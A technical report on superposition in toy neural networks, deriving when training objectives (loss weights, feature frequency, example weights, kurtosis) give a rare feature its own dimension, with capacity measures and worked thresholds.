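# How training objectives decide which features get their own dimension in a neural network

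## The toy model and the measures of a dedicated dimension

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the state of each layer is a list of numbers called activations. The length of that list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent in the layer, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a clause about music in a sentence. There are probably many more useful features than dimensions. Language models hold facts about little-known people, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) presumes that there are more such people than the models have neurons. Training therefore has to leave some features out or make several share dimensions. Which happens to a given feature depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

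A small network with five features and two dimensions can give two features a dimension each, at right angles, and leave out the other three. It can also represent four features as two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines and leave out the fifth, or represent all five as the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues produced all three arrangements in one small network by changing how often the features occurred. How often a feature occurs and how heavily the loss weights errors on it both affect whether it gets its own dimension, part of one, or none.

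Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and weights. They care about what happens to rare features because a complete list of features would help them rule out harmful behaviour such as deliberate deception, and a feature that few inputs activate is easy to miss. A readout along a rare feature's direction responds only to that feature if it has the direction to itself, but unrelated features also trigger the readout if they share the direction.

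### Directions, overlap and neurons

Representations are usually modelled as linear. Each feature i has a representation vector Wᵢ, with a direction and a length in activation space. The activations on any input are the sum of xᵢWᵢ over all features, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on that input and is zero if the feature is inactive. The best-known example is word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". For trained language models, the linear model is an idealisation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts take up several dimensions.

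A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of the activations with Wᵢ. The result is the signal, ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ, plus a term (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ for every other active feature j. These extra terms are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the readout of another because their vectors aren't orthogonal. Orthogonal vectors don't interfere, but m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal vectors.

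Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using vectors that overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define it formally by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's vector must overlap at least one other vector in the set, and some decoder must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify, even if no decoder could recover the features.

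Interference looks worse in a two-dimensional model than it has to be in a real layer. The number of nearly orthogonal vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a wide layer can hold many features with little overlap between any two. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once, and Shi and colleagues caution that keeping each pair of features well separated does not by itself guarantee that the features can be recovered from their sum.

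A feature has a dedicated dimension if its vector is orthogonal to the vectors of all other represented features, so that it alone uses that direction. This is a weaker condition than having a neuron to itself, because each neuron is one axis of the activation space and a dedicated direction need not lie along an axis. If two features lie along two neurons and their vectors are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features (researchers call such a neuron polysemantic). The vectors are still orthogonal, though, and rotating them back restores the original code with no loss. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, draw the same distinction between vectors that sit at an angle to the neurons and vectors that overlap. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things therefore doesn't prove superposition, and a rare feature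 may have a dedicated dimension even if it has no neuron of its own.

### The network and its loss

In a trained language model nobody has a reference list of the features, which makes it hard to check what happened to each. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by training a very small network on artificial data in which every coordinate of the input is, by definition, one feature. The input x is a list of n numbers. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

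h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its column i is the representation vector Wᵢ. The hidden layer h is the bottleneck. Multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each representation vector. The n constants in b are called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Using the same matrix for both steps makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The hidden layer has no activation function, so its neuron axes have no special role. Rotating all the representation vectors together leaves WᵀW, and therefore the output, unchanged.

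Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the first sum runs over inputs and the second over features. The factor Iᵢ is the loss weight of feature i, which Elhage and colleagues call its importance.

Everything about the arrangement of the vectors enters through the n-by-n table WᵀW. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖² and its other entries hold the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ. Prieto and colleagues write each output accordingly as

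xᵢ′ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

with the signal first, the interference second and the bias last. Suppose five vectors of length 1 form the pentagon, the biases are zero, and a single feature is active at strength 1. Before the ReLU its own readout is 1, the readouts of its two neighbours are 0.31 each, and those of the two far corners are −0.81 each. The ReLU removes both negative errors and leaves the 0.31s in place. A negative bias could cancel these too, though it would also lower the output of the active feature. In an opposite pair the only interference from a lone active feature is negative, so the ReLU removes all of it; the pair fails when both features are active and their contributions to h cancel. The bias has another use for features with no vector at all, since it can set their output to the average value of the feature, which is the best constant guess.

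### Loss weight, frequency and example weight

There are three ways to make a feature count for more in training, and it is easy to confuse them.

The loss weight Iᵢ multiplies the squared error on output i for every input, including those where feature i is inactive and the correct output is zero. A higher weight therefore increases the loss both from missing the feature and from interference on its output.

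A feature's frequency is the probability that it is active in a random input. In the toy data this is 1 − S, where S is the sparsity. Frequency is a property of the data, not the loss. The network benefits more often from representing a more frequent feature, but that feature also disturbs the readouts of overlapping features more often. Changing a feature's loss weight does not change how often it disturbs those readouts.

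An example weight multiplies the whole loss on one training example, across all features. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has no example weights, but they are common in practice. In expectation, they act like resampling, so giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. If a feature is active in 1% of inputs and every example that contains it gets a weight of 100, those examples make up slightly more than half of the total weight. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then the same as if the feature were active in about half of all inputs. Features that tend to occur alongside it also become more frequent in effect. A loss weight of 100 on the same feature would instead leave its frequency at 1% and multiply the error on its output by 100 on every input, including the 99% that do not contain it.

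Inverse-frequency weighting sets a weight to one over the frequency, so that rare things count for more. The term can mean weighting features, which changes the loss weights, or weighting examples, which changes the effective data. In a classifier where every example has exactly one class, weighting the loss by class is a form of example weighting.

### Why a linear version keeps only m features

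Without the ReLU, the network has no use for superposition when features are independent. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks by Saxe and co-workers to show why. For inputs of equal variance the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents features at full length. The second penalizes interference. Because it squares each overlap, a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size.

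The five features show how the two sums trade off. With all loss weights equal to 1, two orthogonal vectors of length 1 and three zero vectors give a loss of 3, one for each missing feature. For a pentagon of unit vectors, the first sum, which measures weak signals, is 0, but the second, which measures interference, is 7.5. Shrinking the vectors to a squared length of 2/5 changes the sums to 1.8 and 1.2, for a total loss of 3. So with equal weights, the linear network does no better by sharing dimensions than by dropping three features. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, dropping features is better than using a regular pentagon. Dropping the last three gives a loss of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, while the best regular pentagon gives 9.

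This holds for any number of features. The table WᵀW has rank at most m, so by a standard theorem on low-rank approximation, the smallest possible loss is the sum of the n − m smallest weights. The model reaches that minimum by giving each of the m features with the largest weights its own unit vector, orthogonal to the others.

In the linear case, a feature's frequency matters because it affects the feature's variance. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same toy network with all loss weights equal and gives a formula for the loss from a feature that has no vector and a bias equal to its average value. For strengths uniform between 0 and 1 and frequency p, this loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is the feature's variance. The linear network keeps the m features with the largest product of loss weight and variance. The variance is about 0.031 at a frequency of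 10% and about 0.0033 at 1%, so the rarer feature needs a little over nine times the loss weight to rank equally with the more common one. If all features are equally sparse, the ranking depends only on loss weight.

The linear optimum matches that of principal component analysis, a statistical method that keeps the m directions along which the (weighted) data vary most. Those directions are the features themselves when the features are independent, but real features are often correlated, which makes the directions mixtures of features. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can be useful when features are correlated, since a word like "December" can help reconstruct "Christmas". The calculations here assume independent features, so overlap has no such benefit.

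### Measuring a feature's share of a dimension

The simplest measure is the length of the representation vector, ‖Wᵢ‖. It is close to 1 for a feature that the network represents fully and close to 0 for one that it drops. But length doesn't measure how much a feature shares its dimensions with others, since every feature has length 1 in both the unit pentagon and an opposite pair.

For that Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

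Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared overlap of the vector with itself. The denominator is the sum of the vector's squared overlaps with all vectors, including itself, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The formula is undefined for a vector of length zero, so the capacity is set to 0 in that case. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity dimensionality.

The three arrangements of five features in two dimensions work out as follows, with all nonzero vectors of length 1.

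- A vector orthogonal to all others overlaps only itself, so C = 1/1 = 1. This is the dedicated dimension.
- In an opposite pair, each vector has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so C = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In the pentagon, each vector has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.309 with each of two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the two far corners. The squares are 1, 0.095 (twice) and 0.655 (twice), which add up to 2.5, so C = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

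The capacities add up to 2 whether there are two features at 1, four at 1/2, or five at 2/5. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total capacity in a layer cannot exceed its number of dimensions, and in the experiments of *Spectral Superposition* (2026), trained toy models come close to this limit. Once the total reaches the limit, one feature's capacity can grow only if the capacity of others shrinks. Guo and colleagues use a different measure to count the represented features, the ratio (Σ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σ‖Wᵢ‖⁴, which gives 2, 4 and 5 for the same three arrangements.

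Two features can share a dimension unequally. If one vector in an opposite pair has length 1 and the other has length 1/2, their capacities are 4/5 and 1/5.

Capacity stays the same when all the vectors are scaled up or down together. A vector of length 0.1 that is orthogonal to everything else has a capacity of 1, even though the linear readout returns only 1% of the feature's strength. A claim that a feature has a dedicated dimension therefore needs both measures. Capacity also does not depend on the sign of an overlap. Two identical vectors have a capacity of 1/2 each, as do two opposite vectors. But if the vectors are identical and the biases are zero, both features get the same output when only one is active, and the ReLU removes none of the error.

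## Theory: two features competing for one dimension

A linear network never gains by making independent features share a dimension, but a network with a ReLU on its output can. The smallest network where this happens has two features and one dimension. Either one feature gets the dimension and the other is not represented, or the two share it. This case is simple enough that we can calculate the exact loss of each option, then use those losses to find the loss weight at which a rare feature gets a dedicated dimension.

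### Feature benefit and interference

Elhage and colleagues analyse the loss of the ReLU network by sorting inputs according to how many features are active. If every feature has sparsity S, the expected loss is

L = (1 − S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

where Lₖ collects the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. If no feature is active, the correct output is zero everywhere, so L₀ penalizes only positive biases. As S approaches 1, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none, and L₀ and L₁ dominate. With integrals over strengths from 0 to 1,

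L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ Iᵢ(xᵢ − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ))² dxᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫ Iⱼ ReLU((Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ)² dxᵢ

The two sums correspond to those of the linear loss. One is the error on the active feature's own output, which Elhage and colleagues call "feature benefit". The other is the interference on the outputs of inactive features.

Unlike in the linear loss, the sign of an overlap matters here, because the ReLU removes negative errors, as it did in the pentagon. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, an overlap of −0.8 with feature j adds nothing to the loss, while an overlap of +0.8 adds 0.64Iⱼ. Negative interference therefore doesn't increase the loss when only one feature is active, provided that strengths are never negative. A strength of −1 would turn a readout of −0.8 into +0.8.

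When several features are active, interference also affects the outputs of active features. An active feature's readout often stays above zero, so the ReLU passes the error on. If the readout falls below zero, the ReLU sets it to zero and the feature is lost on that input.

### Whose frequency counts

Elhage and colleagues write this formula for features of equal frequency. If the frequencies differ, each term needs the probability that its active feature occurs alone, which is close to pᵢ when inputs rarely have more than one active feature. With zero biases, the loss on output i is then approximately

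Iᵢpᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)²/3 + IᵢΣⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²/3

The factor 1/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. The first term is the benefit of representing feature i, which scales with its loss weight Iᵢ times its own frequency. The second term is the interference on its output, which scales with Iᵢ times the frequencies of the other features.

Rare features are at a disadvantage because of this. For example, a feature active in 1% of inputs might have an overlap of +0.31, the overlap of neighbours in the pentagon, with a feature active in 50%. Both vectors have length 1 and the biases are zero. The common feature occurs without the rare one in 49.5% of inputs, and each time it adds 0.31 of its strength to the rare feature's output. The resulting loss is about 0.016 times the rare feature's loss weight. The output would be more accurate if the model left the rare feature out and always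 output zero for it, because the loss would then be only 0.0033 times that weight.

A higher loss weight on the rare feature multiplies both figures, so it doesn't change which is smaller. It can still change the arrangement, because it increases the loss from errors on the rare output relative to errors on the common one. Once the weight is high enough, the network can lower its loss by shortening or removing the common feature's vector.

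### An exact calculation

Elhage and colleagues identify three natural ways to store two features in one dimension. The weights can be [1, 0], which ignores the second feature, [0, 1], which ignores the first, or [1, −1], which stores the two as opposites. They calculate the loss of each for equally frequent features and compare the results with trained networks. The calculation below is original to this report and lets the frequencies differ.

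Features 1 and 2 are independent, with frequencies p₁ and p₂ and loss weights I₁ and I₂. When a feature is active, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network has no biases.

- With weights [1, 0], the output for feature 1 is always right and the output for feature 2 is always zero. The error is x₂ whenever feature 2 is active, so the expected loss is I₂p₂/3.
- With weights [0, 1], the expected loss is I₁p₁/3 for the same reason.
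- With weights [1, −1], the hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are right if at most one feature is active. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, each too low by 0.3. In general both outputs are too low by the smaller strength. The square of the smaller of two uniform strengths averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6.

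Feature 2 gets the dimension to itself if dropping feature 1 costs no more than sharing:

I₁p₁/3 ≤ p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6

The frequency p₁ cancels, which leaves

I₂/I₁ ≥ 2/p₂ − 1

A feature that meets this condition is also a better choice than dropping feature 2. By symmetry, feature 1 gets the dimension to itself if I₁/I₂ is at least 2/p₁ − 1.

The threshold depends only on how often feature 2, the feature that would get the dimension, is active. Dropping feature 1 causes an error on every input where feature 1 is active, and on no others. Sharing the dimension causes an error on only a fraction p₂ of those inputs, the ones where feature 2 is also active. The rarer feature 2 is, the less often sharing causes an error, and the higher feature 2's loss weight must be before sharing is worse.

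Suppose feature 1 is active in 50% of inputs and feature 2 in 1%, and both have a loss weight of 1. The features share the dimension, because sharing has a loss of 0.0017, compared with 0.0033 for dropping the rare feature and 0.167 for dropping the common one. (Without the ReLU, the opposite pair would have a loss of 0.17, about a hundred times as much.) The common feature gets the dimension alone if its loss weight is at least 3 times that of the rare one. The rare feature needs a loss weight at least 199 times that of the common one to get the dimension alone.

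### Inverse-frequency loss weights

Inverse-frequency weighting gives the common feature a loss weight of 2 and the rare one a weight of 100. The ratio of 50 is well below the threshold of 199, so the features still share the dimension. Sharing now gives a loss of 0.085, compared with 1/3 for dropping either feature.

The same result holds for other frequencies. The weight ratio is p₁/p₂, and it reaches 2/p₂ − 1 only if p₁ + p₂ is at least 2, which would require both features to be active in every input. With inverse-frequency weights, dropping either feature adds the same amount to the loss, but sharing a dimension still adds little because the features rarely occur together. In the example, the ratio would have to be about four times as large to give the rare feature its own dimension.

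In the ReLU network, inverse-frequency weights don't give the dimension to the rare feature, because the network has an option with lower loss than dropping either feature. The same weights would be enough in a linear network with biases. That network ranks features by loss weight times variance, and the rare feature gets the dimension once the weight ratio reaches about 31. Reasoning from principal component analysis would therefore give the wrong prediction for the ReLU network.

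### Example weights

An example weight multiplies the loss on both outputs for a given input. Suppose both loss weights are 1 and the example weights depend only on which features are active. Let q₁ be the total weight of inputs with only feature 1 active, q₂ that of inputs with only feature 2 active, and q₁₂ that of inputs with both active. The loss is (q₂ + q₁₂)/3 if the model drops feature 2 and (q₁ + q₁₂)/3 if it drops feature 1. If the features share the dimension, the loss is q₁₂/3, because each output contributes q₁₂/6.

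Sharing the dimension is therefore never worse than dedicating it to one feature and dropping the other, whatever the example weights. It is strictly better if inputs with only the first feature and inputs with only the second both have nonzero weight. Sharing produces loss only on inputs that contain both features. Dropping a feature produces the same loss on those inputs, plus loss on inputs that contain only the dropped feature. Giving more weight to inputs with both features therefore increases the loss from either option by the same amount.

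Example weights still affect how large a loss weight the rare feature needs. If every input that contains the feature gets a weight of 100, its effective frequency rises from 1% to 50.3%. The two features remain independent under the new weights, so the threshold formula still applies, and the required ratio of loss weights falls from 199 to 2.98. A larger example weight brings the required ratio closer to 1 but never below it, so in this model example weights alone can't secure a dedicated dimension, although a large enough loss weight can.

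### How the thresholds depend on the assumptions

The calculation fixes the vector lengths at 0 or 1, has no biases and assumes strengths are uniform. The table shows how the thresholds change without these assumptions for the same frequencies of 50% and 1%. All its figures are original calculations.

| Assumptions | Rare feature alone: I₂/I₁ at least | Common feature alone: I₁/I₂ at least |
|---|---|---|
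| Unit vectors, no biases, uniform strengths | 199 | 3 |
| Any vector lengths, no biases, uniform strengths | about 293 | about 3.1 |
| Unit vectors, average output for the dropped feature, uniform strengths | 124 | 2.97 |
| Unit vectors, no biases, every active feature at strength 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Unit vectors, average output for the dropped feature, every active feature at strength 1 | 49 | 0.98 |

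Vector lengths matter because the network can share a dimension unequally. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath derived the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without biases. He represented each feature's inactive state as a probability spike at zero and handled the ReLU by integrating only where its input is positive. His solution gives the loss for any pair of weights, not just three selected ones. McGrath found that the best weights often resemble the three arrangements but differ in length, and that they can shift smoothly as sparsity changes.

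An exact calculation of this kind for this example shows why 199 is too low. At that ratio, an opposite pair of unit vectors has the same loss as a dedicated dimension for the rare feature. But the loss is about 20% lower than that for an opposite pair in which the common feature's vector has length 0.7 and the rare feature's has length 1.1. Raising the loss weight further shortens the common feature's vector until, at a ratio of about 293, removing it gives a lower loss. Just before that point, its length is still a little under 0.4, and the rare feature has a capacity of about 0.9. A ratio above 2/p₂ − 1 is therefore necessary for the rare feature to get a dedicated dimension, but not sufficient.

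Inverse-frequency weights also produce a slightly unequal pair, with the rare feature getting a little more than half the dimension. The best lengths are about 0.96 for the common feature and 1.1 for the rare one, which correspond to capacities of 0.43 and 0.57.

Biases lower the thresholds, because they reduce the loss from a feature without a vector to its variance. For the common feature this is 0.104 by the formula of Guo and colleagues, compared with 0.167 when its output is always zero. Dropping it costs less than before, so the rare feature needs less weight to displace it. The threshold becomes

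I₂/I₁ ≥ (2/p₂)(1 − 3p₁/4) − 1

which is 124 in the example. The figure is again a minimum, because it compares the dedicated dimension with a unit opposite pair that has no biases, and a pair that uses them could do better. Inverse-frequency weights, with their ratio of 50, don't reach it.

Example weights alone never favour a dedicated dimension in the network without biases, but they can when biases let the network output a feature's average value. With equal loss weights, an example weight above about 165 on inputs with the rare feature makes a dedicated dimension for that feature better than the unit opposite pair. Above that weight, the rare feature is effectively active in more than 62.5% of inputs, and sharing causes errors so often that a constant guess for the common feature is more accurate.

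The distribution of feature strengths also has a large effect. Shi and colleagues consider the case where an active feature always has strength 1 and both features have frequency p. With equal loss weights, a dedicated dimension gives a loss of p and an opposite pair gives a loss of 2p², so sharing is better only if p is below 1/2. The pair does worse here than with uniform strengths because two active features cancel exactly and the network outputs zero for both, whereas with uniform strengths part of the stronger one usually remains. For frequencies of 50% and 1%, the rare feature's threshold falls to 99.

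Shi and colleagues point out that predicting the average of the dropped feature would improve the dedicated arrangement in their example. Doing so here lowers the threshold to 49, just below the inverse-frequency ratio of 50. With the inverse-frequency weights, a dedicated dimension for the rare feature then has a loss of 0.50, slightly lower than the 0.51 for an opposite pair of unit vectors. But sharing is still better, because an opposite pair with lengths of 0.8 for the common feature and 1.1 for the rare one has a loss of 0.38, even without biases.

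### Two vectors in the same direction

McGrath's calculation also gives a solution outside the three arrangements. Both vectors point the same way and have a length of about 1/√2, so each output is half the sum of the two strengths. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime and finds it when sparsity is low and both features are important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not expected it for uncorrelated features.

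If both features have frequency p and a loss weight of 1, the confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4 and the unit opposite pair has a loss of p²/3. The confused solution is therefore better when p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. It always has a lower loss than a dedicated dimension without biases, which has a loss of p/3. But with frequencies of 50% and 1% and equal loss weights, the confused solution has about 50 times the loss of the opposite pair, because the common feature keeps producing a false output for the rare one. The confused solution therefore matters for dense features but not for the rare features at issue here.

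McGrath also found that some combinations of sparsity and loss weight give the loss two separate minima. Near a transition, training may reach the better minimum from fewer starting points than the worse one. A trained network therefore won't necessarily switch arrangement at the threshold calculated from the lowest possible loss.

### When the features are correlated

The calculation uses independence to set the probability that both features are active to p₁p₂. If the features are correlated, that probability is some other value q, and the loss of the unit opposite pair is q(I₁ + I₂)/6. The rare feature's threshold becomes 2/c − 1, where c is the probability that the rare feature is active given that the common one is.

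If the two features never occur together, sharing adds no loss, and no finite loss weight makes a dedicated dimension better. If the rare feature occurs only alongside the common one, c is 2% in the example and the threshold falls from 199 to 99. The common feature's threshold also falls, from 3 to 1, because sharing now causes an error every time the rare feature occurs. With equal loss weights, sharing is then no better than dropping the rare feature.

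*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines a measure of overlap, called effective interference, that depends on how often two features are active together. It is zero if they are never active together, whatever the angle between their vectors. For features that are either on or off and have unit vectors, it equals the cosine of the angle times the probability that both are on. In the ReLU network, the sign of the cosine also matters, because two features that never occur together can share a dimension without loss only if their vectors point in opposite directions.

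Positive overlap can give a lower loss when two features usually occur together. Suppose two features are always active at the same time, with independent strengths, equal loss weights and frequency p. The loss is p/3 whether one feature gets the dimension to itself or the two share it with opposite vectors. If both instead get vectors of length 1/√2 in the same direction, the loss falls to p/12, because half the sum of the strengths is a good estimate of each. In toy networks trained by Elhage and colleagues, correlated pairs without enough room did collapse into a single direction for their sum. When there was more room, the networks gave correlated features orthogonal vectors if possible and otherwise placed them close together. Features that never occurred together tended to have negative overlaps.

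Prieto and colleagues found a similar switch in a network with twelve features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same circle as a linear network, so that neighbouring features helped to reconstruct each other. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them as opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. For such features, the effect of sharing a dimension on the loss depends on how many dimensions are available and which features tend to occur together, as well as on frequencies and loss weights.

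## Theory: dividing limited capacity among many features

Comparing arrangements one by one is practical for two features in one dimension, but not for thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues treat the larger problem as dividing a layer's fixed total capacity among its features. They give the conditions under which a feature gets a dedicated dimension, a fraction of one, or none.

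### Why total capacity is limited

The total capacity of n features in m dimensions is at most m. Dividing each row of the overlap matrix WᵀW by its length makes the square of the i-th diagonal entry equal to the capacity Cᵢ. The rows all lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because WᵀW has rank at most m. The i-th entry of a row of length 1 in this subspace is at most the length of the projection onto the subspace of the unit vector along the i-th coordinate axis, so Cᵢ is at most the square of that length. The squared lengths of the n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most m.

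Scherlis and colleagues also prove a converse, that any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is possible for some set of vectors. For example, three features in two dimensions can have capacities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The geometry therefore permits every division of the budget, and the loss determines which one is best.

### The marginal-value rule

For each list of capacities, suppose we minimize the loss over everything else about the network's vectors, such as their lengths and the signs of their overlaps. The minimized loss then depends only on the capacities. If extra capacity never increases it, using the whole budget gives the lowest loss.

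The marginal value of capacity for feature i is the rate at which the loss falls as Cᵢ grows, or −∂L/∂Cᵢ. If two features both have fractional capacities and one has a higher marginal value, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features with fractional capacities must therefore have the same marginal value, λ. A feature with a capacity of 1 can have a higher marginal value, because it can't take any more. A feature with a capacity of 0 can have a lower one, because it has nothing to give up. The conditions are

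- Cᵢ = 0 only if −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≤ λ
- 0 < Cᵢ < 1 only if −∂L/∂Cᵢ = λ
- Cᵢ = 1 only if −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≥ λ

The threshold λ is whatever value makes the capacities add up to m, so whether a feature gets its own dimension depends on the other features as well as on its own effect on the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal value stays above λ as its capacity rises from 0 to 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal value stays below λ over that whole range. Scherlis and colleagues use this to explain why many features in the networks of Elhage and colleagues had capacities of 0 or 1.

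### Diminishing and increasing returns

Whether any feature shares a dimension under these conditions depends on how the feature's marginal value changes as it gains capacity. Under diminishing returns, the first tenth of a dimension reduces the loss more than the last tenth, so spreading capacity over several features is often better than concentrating it.

Under increasing returns, the marginal value of capacity rises as a feature gets more of it. Suppose two features share capacity with equal marginal values, and a little moves from one to the other. The marginal value rises for the feature that gains capacity and falls for the one that loses it, so moving more in the same direction lowers the loss further, until one feature reaches 1 or the other reaches 0. The equal split of marginal values is therefore unstable, and at most one feature can be left with a fraction of a dimension. If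 the whole budget is used, no feature can have a fraction because m is a whole number, so each gets a full dimension or none.

This argument is simplest if each feature's marginal value depends only on its own capacity. In general, a feature's marginal value can also depend on other features' capacities, but Scherlis and colleagues found a model in which it doesn't.

### A model that can be solved exactly

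In the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, the network has to restore each feature on a separate output. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the network instead has to compute a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

where the coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total plus a bias. With one neuron per feature the network could compute y exactly. With fewer, some neurons have to work for several features.

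The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Besides the vᵢ, the only property of the data that affects the expected loss is the kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴. Kurtosis is high if a variable is usually near zero and occasionally very large. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from giving xᵢ² the wrong coefficient. The second is interference. When two vectors overlap, squaring the weighted sums produces terms in xᵢxⱼ, which don't occur in the target. The definition of capacity lets us replace the overlaps:

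L = Σᵢ [(k − 1)(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2‖Wᵢ‖⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1)]

Each feature's part of the loss now depends only on its own length and capacity. The marginal value of capacity is 2(‖Wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ)², so features that share must have the same ratio of squared length to capacity. In their formulas for this model, Scherlis and colleagues use λ for that ratio instead of the marginal value, which is then 2λ². With the best length for each capacity, the ratio is

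‖Wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)

It equals (k − 1)vᵢ/2 at a capacity of 0 and vᵢ at a capacity of 1. If k is above 3, the ratio falls in between, which means diminishing returns. Setting it equal to λ gives the optimal capacity

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The network drops a feature if (k − 1)vᵢ/2 is below λ and gives it a full dimension if vᵢ is above λ. If k is below 3, returns are increasing, and the m features with the largest vᵢ get a dimension each, much as in the linear autoencoder.

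### How sparsity raises kurtosis

Suppose a feature is active with probability p. To keep its variance at 1 as p falls, its strength when active has to grow. Scherlis and colleagues show that the feature's kurtosis k then equals the kurtosis of its active strengths divided by p. If those strengths are uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, k = 9/(5p). A feature that is always active has a kurtosis of 1.8, one active in 20% of inputs has 9, and one active in 1% has 180. The critical value of 3 is reached when the feature is active in 60% of inputs.

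The distribution of a feature's strength when it is active also matters. If the strength is always either +c or −c, the kurtosis is 1/p, where p is the feature's frequency, and sharing requires a frequency below one third. If the strength is normally distributed, the kurtosis is 3/p, so any frequency below 100% gives diminishing returns.

A higher kurtosis k favors sharing dimensions because it increases the loss from leaving out a feature relative to the loss from interference. Omitting feature i adds vᵢ²(k − 1) to the loss, since the variance of xᵢ² is k − 1. Interference comes from the unwanted product xᵢxⱼ, whose variance is 1 whatever the kurtosis.

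The formulas imply that giving a feature half a dimension leaves 2/(k + 1) of the loss that dropping it would cause. For a feature active 20% of the time, this fraction is one fifth, so the first half of the dimension removes 80% of the loss and the second half removes 20%. For a feature that is always active, the first half removes 29% and the second half 71%. Two equally important features competing for one dimension should therefore share it if they are sparse, but one should get all of it if they are dense.

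### Six features in three dimensions

In one example, six features, each with a kurtosis of 9, share three dimensions. Five have an importance of 1 and the sixth has an importance of V. If V is also 1, each feature gets half a dimension.

If the sixth feature has a full dimension, the other five share the remaining two and have a capacity of 0.4 each. Their ratio of squared length to capacity is 8/(2 + 6 × 0.4) = 1.82. The sixth feature's ratio at a capacity of 1 is V, so it keeps the full dimension if V is at least 1.82. If the sixth feature has no capacity, the other five have 0.6 each and a ratio of 8/(2 + 6 × 0.6) = 1.43. The sixth feature's ratio at zero capacity is 4V, so the network drops it if V is at most 0.36.

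The general formulas of Scherlis and colleagues give the same boundaries. In terms of n features and m dimensions, the feature gets a full dimension if

V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1) / ((k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)) = 40/22 ≈ 1.82

and nothing if

V ≤ 2(n − 1) / ((k − 3)m + 2(n − 1)) = 10/28 ≈ 0.36

Between these values its capacity rises smoothly, and the other five features divide the rest equally.

| Importance V | Capacity of the sixth feature | Capacity of each other feature |
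|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

At k = 3 both boundaries are at V = 1. Every feature's marginal value is then constant, so the sixth feature goes straight from no capacity to a full dimension as V passes 1. When all six are equally important, every division that uses the whole budget has the same loss.

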